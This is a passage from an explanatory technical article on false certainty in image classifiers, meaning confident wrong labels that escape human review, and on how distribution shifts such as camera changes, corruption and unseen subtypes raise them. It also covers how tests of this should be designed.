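# False certainty in image classifiers: measuring confident errors when the images change

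## What false certainty is and why it matters in use

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. For a chest X-ray, the labels might be "normal" and "COVID-19"; for a photograph, they might be a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on pictures with known labels. The network also outputs numbers that its operator can use to compute an uncertainty score, and many operators use that score to decide whether a person looks at the picture. False certainty is a wrong label with an uncertainty score low enough for the label to be treated as safe to act on.

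### From picture to probability

A network works through a picture in stages and ends with a list of numbers, its features. In ViT-B/16, a common vision network, the list has 768 entries. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, set out the usual last steps. A final layer takes weighted sums of the features and produces one raw score for each label, a logit. A function with the name softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

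pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three labels gives a photograph the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax converts these into the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the network chooses "cat". Confidence is the probability of the chosen label, so here it is 0.844.

These probabilities only measure each label's score relative to the others. Subtracting 10 from all three logits leaves the softmax output at 0.844, even though every raw score is now far below zero. For this reason, Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) objected in *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* to reading the softmax output as the network's overall confidence, but it is still called confidence.

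Predictive entropy is the other common score. It takes in every label's probability and measures how widely the classifier spreads them:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log C, when all C labels are equally probable, so dividing by log C gives a scale from 0 to 1. Some systems average the probabilities over several networks, or over repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off, before computing entropy.

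The cat photograph has an entropy of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, which may be surprising given its confidence of 0.844. An operator who accepts every label with confidence above 0.8 would accept this one, but one who accepts only entropies below 0.3 would send it for review. Specialists also misjudge the conversion. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) puts the confidence needed to meet an entropy limit of 0.1 with two labels at about 0.93. The formula gives about 0.987, and a confidence of 0.93 corresponds to an entropy of 0.37.

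Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It applies only to a large set of predictions, not to a single one. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it assigns with 80% confidence are correct, as are about 95% of those it assigns with 95% confidence.

### What happens to the label

The operator picks a threshold, usually written τ. Predictions on the safe side of τ count as certain and are used directly. The rest go to a person, or sometimes to a slower model. This is called selective classification. *ShiftGuard* (2026) traces it to Chow's "reject option" and a formal treatment by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Geifman and El-Yaniv later applied it to deep networks and provided a way to choose the threshold that gives a statistical guarantee on the error rate of the accepted predictions.

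Coverage is the share of predictions that the operator accepts as certain. At 90% coverage, a hospital that receives 1,000 X-rays acts on 900 labels and asks a radiologist to read the other 100 images. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and gives the radiologist more images to read.

Much of the motivation for this procedure comes from medicine. *Objective evaluation of deep uncertainty predictions for COVID-19 detection* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a doctor asking a colleague for a second opinion. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 130 medical imaging papers, gives preventing "silent errors" as a main reason for picking out uncertain images for human review. But the procedure only prevents the errors that the score picks out. If 15 of the hospital's 900 accepted labels are wrong, the radiologist's work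 on the other 100 images will not reveal any of them.

### The four outcomes

A classifier's label is right or wrong, and its score marks it as certain or uncertain. Asgharnezhad and colleagues gave the four combinations the names this field now uses. They used networks that sorted chest X-rays into normal and COVID-19, and chose an entropy threshold of 0.3 as a good compromise. The table's examples of true certainty and true uncertainty are images from their study, and the other two examples are invented to match.

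| Outcome | Label | Score | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True certainty (TC) | right | certain | A healthy person's X-ray gets "normal" with entropy 0.17 | The label stands, correctly |
| False uncertainty (FU) | right | uncertain | A healthy person's slightly blurred X-ray gets "normal" with entropy 0.50 | A radiologist looks and confirms it |
| False certainty (FC) | wrong | certain | A COVID-19 patient's X-ray gets "normal" with entropy 0.10 | The label stands and nobody looks |
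| True uncertainty (TU) | wrong | uncertain | A healthy person's X-ray gets "COVID-19" with entropy 0.45 | A radiologist looks and can correct it |

The split is older than the names. In *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti and Gal (2018) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They cut the scenes into small patches and counted how many were accurate or inaccurate, and certain or uncertain. A year later, Mobiny and colleagues applied the same split to whole images, using the vocabulary of medical tests. They called an uncertain prediction a "positive", so false certainty appears in their paper as a false negative, which matters when comparing older results.

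Asgharnezhad and colleagues cite Mukhoti and Gal as a motivation, so their claim that the table is novel applies more to the names and some of the rates than to the idea. The names already appear in the preprint, *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection* (2020). *An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Defect Detection in Casting Products* (2021) then used them in factory inspection.

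Asgharnezhad and colleagues call false certainty "the worst outcome" and false uncertainty a fortunate one, since the label was right. Mukhoti and Gal had already built this asymmetry into their measures, which expect confident predictions to be accurate but allow unconfident ones to be right or wrong. The difference matters because a radiologist can spend a few minutes checking a wrong label that has a high uncertainty score, but one with a low score goes into the patient's record, and the next doctor plans treatment from it. Shin and Kim write that such errors "propagate silently". Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, adds that they create a "false sense of security", because the user has a number that appears to support the label. This worry applies even where a person sees every image, since people are likely to look less carefully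 at cases the system marks as safe.

False uncertainty is still a problem. An operator could eliminate false certainty by sending every image to a person, but then the classifier would save no work.

### Neither low accuracy nor poor calibration

Accuracy counts all errors alike. Suppose two classifiers each label 93% of 1,000 images correctly, the accuracy that *ShiftGuard* uses as its example, so each makes 70 errors. If the first classifier's score flags 60 of its errors for review, 10 wrong labels go into use. If the second classifier's score flags only 10, 60 wrong labels go into use. Their accuracy is the same, but their FC%, the share of all predictions that are falsely certain, is 1% for the first and 6% for the second.

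Good calibration does not eliminate confident errors, although it is closely related to the problem and people often treat it as the cure. A perfectly calibrated classifier is still wrong on 5% of the predictions it makes at 95% confidence. If it makes 10,000 such predictions, an operator who acts on predictions above 0.9 confidence will act on about 500 wrong labels. Recalibration cannot remove these errors, because the calibration is already correct. An operator who chooses that threshold accepts them, knowingly or not.

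A classifier can also be well calibrated when its confidence scores are useless for telling its errors from its correct labels. If it assigns confidence 0.93 to every image and is right on 93% of them, its calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate the two. Gharoun and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in the standard measure of calibration, which groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A high-confidence group can contain both right and wrong predictions, and averaging hides the wrong ones.

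A poorly calibrated system can also be useful for flagging errors, as Asgharnezhad and colleagues found. All three of their systems were overconfident, and even in the best one, confidence and accuracy differed by almost 10 percentage points on average. Yet at the threshold of 0.3, the systems flagged between 78% and 83% of their wrong labels. They also flagged between 22% and 30% of the right ones, so the radiologist would have had to review many images unnecessarily. The test set was small, with about 130 images, so an accuracy of 94% leaves around eight errors for each trained network, though the team repeated the experiment 100 times.

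Valdenegro-Toro suggests that any wrong prediction with confidence above 1/C, where C is the number of labels, can count as overconfident. The highest of C probabilities can never be lower than 1/C, so this definition covers practically every error a classifier makes. False certainty is narrower because it depends on the confidence threshold at which somebody stops checking. The same wrong label can be falsely certain in one hospital but not in another with a higher threshold.

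### When the pictures change

Operators choose a threshold using images they already have, but later images may differ from the ones the network learned from, a difference called a distribution shift. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) separates shifts in which the correct label is still one of the classifier's labels from shifts that introduce something outside those labels. It illustrates the range of shifts with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears.

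Corruption is the simplest shift, where the photograph still shows a bear but is noisy, blurred or badly exposed. Jaeger and colleagues used a standard set of 15 corruptions in their experiments, each at five strengths. Valdenegro-Toro converted a photograph of a meal to greyscale and ran it through Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and labels the separate objects in a scene. The network labelled plates of food "person", with confidences of 77% and 81%.

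A change of site or camera can be much harder to notice, since the new pictures may look fine. For example, a hospital might buy a different scanner, or a clinic with its own imaging protocol might start using the classifier. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) calls this "acquisition shift".

Unseen subtypes are new varieties of a class that the network already has. If the training pictures of apes left out some breeds, a photograph of one of those breeds still has a correct answer, "ape", but the training set has no example close to it. In medicine, an unseen subtype could be an unusual form of a known disease.

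When an image belongs to a wholly new class, the classifier has no correct label to choose. The ape-and-bear classifier must label a meerkat either "ape" or "bear". Jaeger and colleagues count the meerkat as a near case, because it is also an animal, and a picture of a house number as a far one. Every label the classifier gives such pictures is wrong, so every label that passes the threshold is a false certainty. In a hospital, the new class might be a disease that was absent from the training images.

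A classifier can label a shifted image correctly. If it labels the unfamiliar breed of ape "ape", sending the image to a person wastes effort. Jaeger and colleagues criticise a line of research for testing whether a score can detect unusual images when its stated purpose is to detect wrong labels. Classifiers also make confident errors on ordinary images. Measuring false certainty under a shift therefore requires the correct label for each new image as well as its uncertainty score.

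### A case from brain scans

In *Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification*, Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues (2023) had the correct labels for three collections of DAT-SPECT scans. DAT-SPECT is a brain scan that uses a radioactive tracer to show the dopamine transporter, a protein that declines in Parkinson's disease. Doctors order it when symptoms leave the diagnosis uncertain. In this study, five networks voted on whether each scan was "normal" or "reduced".

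To identify uncertain scans without a numerical threshold, the team trained two further groups of networks, one penalized heavily for missing a reduced scan and the other for false alarms. The system flagged a scan as uncertain when the two groups disagreed about it. The idea is that the difference in penalties changes the result for borderline scans but not for clear ones.

All training used 1,250 scans from one hospital in Hamburg, and the first test used 490 more from the same collection. The internal test set came from the same hospital but from a camera of a different design, which gives sharper images with more contrast. To widen the difference, the team also left out two image corrections that the training scans had. The external test set came from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, a research project whose scans had lower contrast than the training scans. A few of the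 counts below were calculated from the percentages the team reported.

| | Same collection | Internal set, other camera | External set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 490 | 640 | 645 |
| Wrong labels | 10 | 38 | 13 |
| Scans flagged as uncertain | 21 (4.3%) | 25 (3.9%) | 42 (6.5%) |
| Wrong and flagged (TU) | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong and not flagged (FC) | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Wrong labels among unflagged scans | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

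On familiar scans, the system worked as its designers had hoped, flagging nine of the ten errors. The reference label for the tenth was open to doubt. The system also flagged scans more often when expert readings had differed (15 of 38) than when they had all agreed (6 of 452).

With the new camera at the same hospital, the share of wrong labels roughly tripled, from 2.0% to 5.9%. Falsely certain labels rose from 1 in 490 to 18 in 640, about a fourteenfold increase in the rate, though that multiple is very rough because it starts from a single case. Of the 38 errors with the new camera, 37 were reduced scans labelled "normal", so at least 17 of the 18 unflagged errors were abnormal scans that would have passed as healthy. The study was retrospective and no patient's care depended on these labels, but in routine use nothing would have prompted anyone to look at those scans again.

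Differences in contrast may explain the direction of the errors, although the team did not test this. Disease weakens the signal in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, relative to its surroundings. The new camera strengthens that contrast, which could make a diseased brain resemble the healthy ones in the training set. The external set had lower contrast than the training set, and 12 of its 13 errors were of the opposite kind, with normal scans labeled "reduced".

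Budenkotte and colleagues conclude that their check is rather robust, and treat the internal set as exceptional. That seems fair for the external set, though it had only 13 errors, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate from 92% to 85%. The flags were still useful in the internal set, where 20 of the 25 flagged scans were wrong, but a hospital would still have accepted the other 18 errors. One experienced reader, who read every scan at least twice, provided the reference labels for that set, so some of the 18 may be disputable, but probably not most.

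The hospital could not have detected the rise in errors from the number of flagged scans. The system flagged 3.9% of scans from the new camera, slightly less than the 4.3% it flagged in the old collection, even though the errors tripled. It flagged 6.5% of the external set, where accuracy was 98.0%, the same as in the old collection.

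## Why classifiers stay confident on unfamiliar images

In the brain-scan study, errors tripled with a new camera, but the share of scans flagged barely changed. That system compared groups of networks. An ordinary confidence score has a similar weakness, with causes that are easier to trace. The first is the softmax function, which can only compare the labels a classifier already has.

### No output for "none of these"

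The ape-and-bear classifier has no output for "neither", so when it meets a meerkat, softmax divides all the probability between its two labels.

An even split would at least send the meerkat to a person, and the softmax formula allows one. But with two labels, confidence depends only on the gap d between the higher logit and the lower one:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 0 between the two logits gives a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.881, a gap of 4 gives 0.982 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. Confidence depends only on this gap, and training makes moderate gaps common. The classifier therefore labels the meerkat confidently whenever its features produce a moderate gap, even if both logits are low.

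### Why training widens the gaps

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the training images. The loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When a two-label network is right, the loss is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between the two labels' logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities.

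| Gap d | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The predicted label is already correct in every row, so widening the gap from 2 to 4 corrects no mistakes. It still reduces the loss by 86%, so training adjusts the weights to widen the gap. The loss is above zero at any finite gap, so a wider gap always lowers it further.

Errors on the training images favour narrower gaps. A wrong label with a gap of 8 has a loss of about 8, more than sixty times the loss of a right label with a gap of 2, so wide gaps add a lot to the total loss while the network still mislabels many training images. But large networks often end up fitting nearly all of these images. After that, little limits the gaps apart from regularisation, usually a penalty that keeps the weights small.

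In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) showed that, in an idealised case with classes of equal size, the training loss is lowest when the images of each class form a tight cluster in the final features and the clusters are evenly spaced, as far apart as regularisation allows. They also examined trained networks, from a small digit classifier to a network with 1,000 labels, and found that the final-layer weights came reasonably close to this even spacing.

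An image unlike any in the training set contributes nothing to the average loss, so no training step lowers the network's confidence on it. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020), give this as a simple explanation of confident errors, and call the output "unregulated and unstable" where training data are absent. They did not test the explanation directly, but it fits the mathematics, because the network still computes logits for the unfamiliar image with weights that training tuned to produce wide gaps between logits.

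### Far from the training images

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves how a large family of networks, those built from ReLU units, behaves on inputs extremely far from the training data. A ReLU unit passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

As long as the same units stay on and the rest stay off, each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. When the pixels change enough, some units switch and a different set of weights applies. The on-off patterns divide the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights. Every region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

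Now take an image x, multiply all its pixel values by a number α, and let α grow. The input moves along a straight line. It cannot leave a region and come back later, since the region is convex, and it will eventually run out of new regions to enter. Beyond some value of α it stays in one region for good. The logit for label k is then

zₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ holds that region's weights for the label and aₖ is the constant. Every logit changes at a steady rate as α grows. The label with the steepest rate overtakes the others, the gap widens in proportion to α, and confidence tends to 1.

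Suppose the rates for two labels differ by 2 and the constants are negligible. Multiplying the image by 1, 2 and 4 then gives score gaps of 2, 4 and 8, and confidence rises from 0.881 to 0.982 to 0.9997, even though the image contains no more evidence for the label.

The theorem holds for every starting image except the few for which two labels tie for the steepest rate. It also requires that no two labels have identical weights within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common form of recalibration, only delays the rise in confidence. But the effect depends on the network's design. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond according to how close an input is to the training examples, give all labels nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those examples.

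In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà extended the argument to inputs where one value grows and the others stay fixed. This case matters for medical records, where a single measurement can be far outside its usual range. If every input value affects every logit in the final region, the network's probabilities settle at fixed values. They proved that predictive entropy and several other uncertainty scores then level off too, including scores that average over several networks. This is weaker than proving that the scores show certainty, because networks in a group can settle on different labels, and their average can then stay uncertain indefinitely. But the score still stops rising as the input becomes more unusual.

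Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values normally run from 0 to 1 and an image cannot be multiplied by an ever larger number and still be an image. A blurred photograph is not "far away" in their sense, because blurring only averages neighbouring pixels. The theorem also does not cover vision transformers such as ViT-B/16, which use other kinds of units.

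Hein and colleagues also tested for the effect within the valid range of pixel values. They multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a network gave 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then forced the values back into the valid range, from 0 to 1. Depending on the network, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. Networks can therefore be confident about meaningless images with valid pixel values, but a camera is unlikely to produce such images. The proof shows that ReLU networks don't guarantee lower confidence farther from the training data, but experiments are needed to measure how often confidence fails to fall on real pictures.

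### Why confidence often falls anyway

Classifiers are usually less confident on images from classes they weren't trained on. Pearce and colleagues point out that if softmax confidence held no information about unfamiliarity, it would rank a familiar image above a new one only half the time. In published tests, the familiar image ranks higher in 75% to 99% of pairs. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically raise that figure by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

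They argue that a deep network works as a filter. Its final features respond to whatever separates the training classes, and a picture without those patterns produces weak features or unusual combinations of them. Weak features lead to small logits, small gaps between them and low confidence. The team trained a small network on three of the handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing. In the examples they show, the overall strength of the features was between 8 and 10 for the digits and below 4 for the clothing. Confidence was 1.0 for every digit and between 0.56 and 0.99 for the clothing.

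When Pearce and colleagues swapped the two collections, training a network on clothing and testing it on digits, it gave two of the four digits shown confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. One of them had features as strong as those of some real clothing. They use the term "overlap" for cases where an unfamiliar image's features fall among those of a known class. In their diagnostic experiments, overlap caused the high confidence more often than the runaway extrapolation described in the ReLU proof.

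Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary pictures show that a partial fall in confidence gives little protection. One of their networks learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 94.9% on familiar test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. When a familiar image was paired with a house number, the familiar image had the higher confidence in 85% of pairs, which is within the range that Pearce and colleagues describe. But a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images would also accept 78% of the house numbers, all of them wrongly labelled. The same threshold would accept 67% of classroom photographs.

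Both papers can be right because they measure different properties of the score. A score can rank most pairs correctly and still lead an operator to accept most of the new images, because keeping nearly all the familiar ones requires a low threshold.

Resemblance seems to matter more than distance, at least for simple images. At the same 95% setting, Hein and colleagues' digit network would accept 37% of handwritten letters, 12% of clothing pictures and 0.3% of grey photographs. But how similar images look to a person doesn't reliably predict which ones a network will accept. The CIFAR-10 network, trained on animals and vehicles, would accept more house numbers than other photographs of objects, even though house numbers look less like its training images to most people.

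### Corrupted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large comparison of uncertainty scores on shifted images. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, making 80 distorted versions of each test set. They then compared plain softmax confidence with six alternatives on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet.

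Their results include the expected calibration error (ECE), the standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions. For the plain network on CIFAR-10, the median ECE over the distorted versions was 12.7 percentage points, and in the worst quarter it was at least 28.8. The figures for ImageNet were 10.2 and 16.4. Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the distortions grew stronger, but some methods worsened much less than others.

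Good results on undistorted images did not usually carry over to distorted ones. Ovadia and colleagues recalibrated a network until it was well calibrated on familiar images, but its ECE still rose sharply when the images were strongly distorted. These networks are old, but the finding has held up in the newer work on subtypes.

An ECE of 28.8 points does not show whether confidence stayed the same or fell too slowly. Experiments from 2026 measured how much confidence changed, but they used corruption mainly as a comparison for a less visible change.

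### New varieties of a known class

Li and Hoiem trained a ResNet-18, a modest network for its time, on four tasks using natural photographs. They tested it on images like those in its training set and on unfamiliar images that still had a correct label. For three of the tasks, they made the unfamiliar set by withholding some varieties of each class from training.

| Task | Withheld from training | Wrong labels, familiar → unfamiliar | ECE, familiar → unfamiliar |
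|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | People under 18 or over 59 | 2.8% → 14.7% | 1.3 → 10.9 points |
| Cat or dog | 3 cat breeds and 5 dog breeds | 1.6% → 9.5% | 1.0 → 7.8 points |
| Mammal, bird, fish, or reptile or amphibian | Half the subclasses of each | 10.4% → 29.1% | 4.8 → 18.7 points |

Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of average confidence if the network was overconfident throughout. By this estimate, confidence fell by about 2 points on the face task, while accuracy fell by 12. On the four animal groups, confidence fell by about 5 points and accuracy by 19.

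Li and Hoiem also counted the errors among labels with at least 99% confidence, which comes close to measuring false certainty directly. On the face task, such a label was 12 times as likely to be wrong when the person's age was outside the training range. An operator using a seemingly cautious threshold of 0.99 would have accepted those labels.

The result was milder in their remaining task, where the network learned to recognise 20 kinds of object in one collection of Flickr photographs. The unfamiliar images came from another collection that different people had gathered from the same site. ECE rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 points. The recorded error rose from 19.5% to 45.5%, but Li and Hoiem suspect that the increase partly reflects how rare some objects are in the second collection.

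Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale. They trained networks to name broad categories, such as "dog" or "bird", from some subtypes of each category, then tested them on others. Their largest test used 25 ImageNet categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 held back. Two more tests, one with living things and one with man-made objects, came from BREEDS, a benchmark built from ImageNet for this purpose. In the iNaturalist test, the networks had to name an organism's biological order, and 3,427 species were held back. CIFAR-100, which has tiny images, served as a check.

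The team used five network designs, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, but used only two of them on CIFAR-100. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, the study's main network, and for the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| Test | Accuracy, seen → unseen subtypes | Average confidence, seen → unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% |
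| BREEDS, living things | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% |
| BREEDS, man-made objects | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% |

Across all designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on the ImageNet, BREEDS and CIFAR-100 tests and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by 2 to 16 points. The reported numbers come from single training runs, so small differences between designs mean little, but a second run gave similar gaps. ViT-B/16 did worst on the three tests derived from ImageNet. This may be due more to its training than its design, since transformers usually need more data than these tests supply, and this one reached only 63% accuracy even on the seen man-made objects.

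Su and colleagues' statement that confidence "barely follows" accuracy is fair for iNaturalist but somewhat understates how much confidence fell elsewhere. On the 25 ImageNet categories, the share of predictions with confidence above about 0.93 fell from 80% to 50%. An operator using a strict confidence threshold would probably notice if most incoming images were new subtypes.

At a looser threshold, which flags 5% of images of seen subtypes, ResNet-50 flagged between 12% and 16% of the unseen ones on the ImageNet and BREEDS tests and only 6% on iNaturalist. These figures give a lower bound on false certainty. On the 25 ImageNet categories, 39% of the labels for unseen subtypes were wrong. Even if every flagged image had been an error, at least 23% of these labels would have been both wrong and accepted. For seen subtypes, that share could not have been above 9%, because only 9% of the labels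 were wrong.

Confidence was also a less reliable guide to which labels were correct when the subtypes were unseen. On the same test, a randomly chosen correct label had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for seen subtypes and 78% of the time for unseen ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score cannot fix this, because it doesn't change the order of the predictions.

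Performance fell much more in some categories than in others, which the averages don't show. The "big cat" category had three subtypes in training. Its accuracy was 96.0% on those and 5.3% on new ones, where ECE reached 80.6 points, so the network was nearly always wrong and highly confident. The list also has a separate "cat" category, which may account for some of the errors. The "dog" category had 117 subtypes in training, and its accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on new ones.

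Calibration seems to worsen less on unseen subtypes when a category's training images are more varied. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four, keeping the number of images per category fixed, the rise in ECE from seen to unseen subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points. More photographs of the same three big cats would therefore probably not have helped much.

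These results fit the overlap explanation better than the distance explanation. Training a network only on the label "dog" doesn't require it to separate breeds, so a new breed's features overlap with those of familiar breeds. Su and colleagues found that the features of images from unseen subtypes were slightly closer to the nearest training category than those from seen subtypes. This closeness helps when the nearest category is the right one, but when it is the wrong one, the image's features still look typical of that category and the network's confidence is correspondingly high.

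### How much warning each change gives

Su and colleagues tested whether confidence responds differently to corruption than to new subtypes by applying 15 standard corruptions to the photographs of seen subtypes. For each corruption, they estimated the strength that would reduce accuracy as much as the new subtypes had, then compared the falls in confidence. Averaged over the four larger tests, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9. Corruption lowered confidence more on all four tests, although on iNaturalist only 3 of the 15 corruptions could be matched to the new subtypes' loss of accuracy.

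The table shows two of those matched comparisons alongside Hein and colleagues' result for new classes. It lists accuracy on house numbers as zero because none of the ten labels is correct for those images.

| Change in the images | Test | Fall in accuracy | Fall in average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 25 ImageNet categories | 30 points | 19 points |
| Unseen subtypes | 25 ImageNet categories | 30 points | 11 points |
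| Corruption | iNaturalist | 13 points | 8 points |
| Unseen subtypes | iNaturalist | 13 points | 4 points |
| New classes | CIFAR-10 network on house numbers | 91 points | 15 points |

A drop in confidence warns of lower accuracy most clearly when images are corrupted, but even then confidence falls only a little over 60% as much as accuracy. For unseen subtypes, it falls roughly a third as much.

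The contrast between new subtypes and corruption may not hold for every network. Su and colleagues compared the two only on ResNet-50, and mostly on networks trained from scratch, whereas many operators start from a network already trained on a large collection. When the team used features learned from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the contrast nearly disappeared, with confidence falling 52% as much as accuracy for subtypes and 56% as much for corruption. The network was still overconfident on the new subtypes, but less than when trained from scratch. Earlier training does not always help this much. Li and Hoiem's network had already learned from photographs of places, but its confidence fell only an estimated 14% to 26% as much as its accuracy on their three tasks with withheld varieties.

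An operator may get no warning when the camera or site changes, as with the brain scans, but calibration barely changed on Li and Hoiem's second Flickr collection. Two cases this different do not support a general rule, so the operator cannot assume either outcome.

Even when confidence falls, the size of the drop is a poor guide to how many predicted labels are wrong. Average confidence dropped by 19 points on the corrupted ImageNet photographs, where about 60% of the predicted labels were still right, but by only 15 points on the house numbers, where all of them were wrong.

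## Setting up the test: images, confidence score and threshold

Two testers can examine the same classifier and report very different amounts of false certainty, because the figure depends on the images, the confidence score they compute from the network's output, and the threshold. They should settle all three before they see any results on shifted images. Otherwise they can easily keep whichever combination looks best.

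### Matching the images to the expected change

Image corruption lowers a classifier's confidence much more than new subtypes do, so a good result on blurred photographs is weak evidence that the classifier will do well on new breeds of dog. A tester therefore needs a list of the changes that will probably occur in use, and a labelled test set for each. Researchers have published several such test sets suited to networks trained on everyday objects, and a few for medicine and wildlife.

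| Expected change | Test set | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur or bad exposure | ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with 15 artificial corruptions, each at five strengths |
| Odd angles and backgrounds | ObjectNet | Household objects that people photographed in unusual positions and rooms |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | ImageNet-R | Artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes |
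| Natural photographs that are hard to classify | ImageNet-A | Photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that an older network got wrong |
| New varieties of a known class | BREEDS | Broad ImageNet categories, with some subtypes kept out of training |
| A new hospital or camera site | WILDS | Several collections, including tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera sites |

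ImageNet-A needs the most care. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled, so a high error rate is part of the design. The set is useful for comparing classifiers on hard images, but FC% on it does not estimate how often confident errors will happen in use.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R also cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and testers often drop the other 800 outputs before they apply softmax. This raises confidence, because fewer labels share the probability. If a classifier gives a photograph logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, dropping the fox raises the confidence in "cat" from 0.844 to 0.881. The classifier will use all its outputs once it is deployed, so the test should keep them all.

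A subtype is new to a network only if it was absent from all earlier training. Jaeger and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet, and one of their tests used BREEDS, which consists of ImageNet photographs. The ViT labelled 75.9% of the "unseen" subtypes correctly, against 63.6% for a ResNet-50 that they trained for the task. Some of that advantage may come from pretraining on those subtypes.

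Public test sets only approximate the changes that one operator will face. If a hospital is about to install a new scanner, a few hundred correctly labelled scans from that machine are probably more useful than any public test set. A sample of that size still gives only a rough estimate of how often false certainty occurs. With 18 falsely certain labels among 640 scans, as in the brain-scan study, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 4.4%. The scans must also be a random sample of everything that arrives. If the hospital labels only the scans that the system sent for review, it will find no false certainty, because the system doesn't send falsely certain scans to the reviewer.

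Each test set should have its own result, because a pooled result mostly reflects the largest set, and the sizes are often arbitrary. In Jaeger and colleagues' study, the CIFAR-10 classifier had 9,000 ordinary test images and 750,000 corrupted ones, so the ordinary images would have been about 1% of the pooled set. Each strength of a corruption should also have its own result, because an average over five strengths can hide the fact that a classifier copes with light noise but fails badly with heavy noise.

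### Images that belong to no known class

Every confident prediction on an image from a new class is wrong, so FC% depends heavily on how many of these images the tester includes.

Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network accepted 78% of images of house numbers at a threshold that kept 95% of familiar photographs. With the same classifier and threshold, house numbers add 0.8 points to FC% if they make up 1% of the test set and 39 points if they make up half.

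Accuracy has the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 94.3% of ordinary images. Its recorded accuracy fell to 45.9% when they added 10,000 images from new classes, and to 24.6% when they added 26,032. Every added image counted as an error, so accuracy was the same whether the 10,000 images came from CIFAR-100 or from another collection, TinyImageNet.

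It is safer to report a separate figure for the share of new-class images that the classifier accepts. An operator who expects one meerkat in every 200 photographs can multiply that share by 0.005 to estimate what the meerkats will add to FC%. Reporting it separately also keeps errors on familiar images out of the new-class result. Jaeger and colleagues removed those errors from their new-class tests for a similar reason. The usual test for spotting unusual images treats every familiar image as one to keep, even when the classifier mislabels it, so a confidence score does better on the test if it lets that error through.

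### Errors that may not be errors

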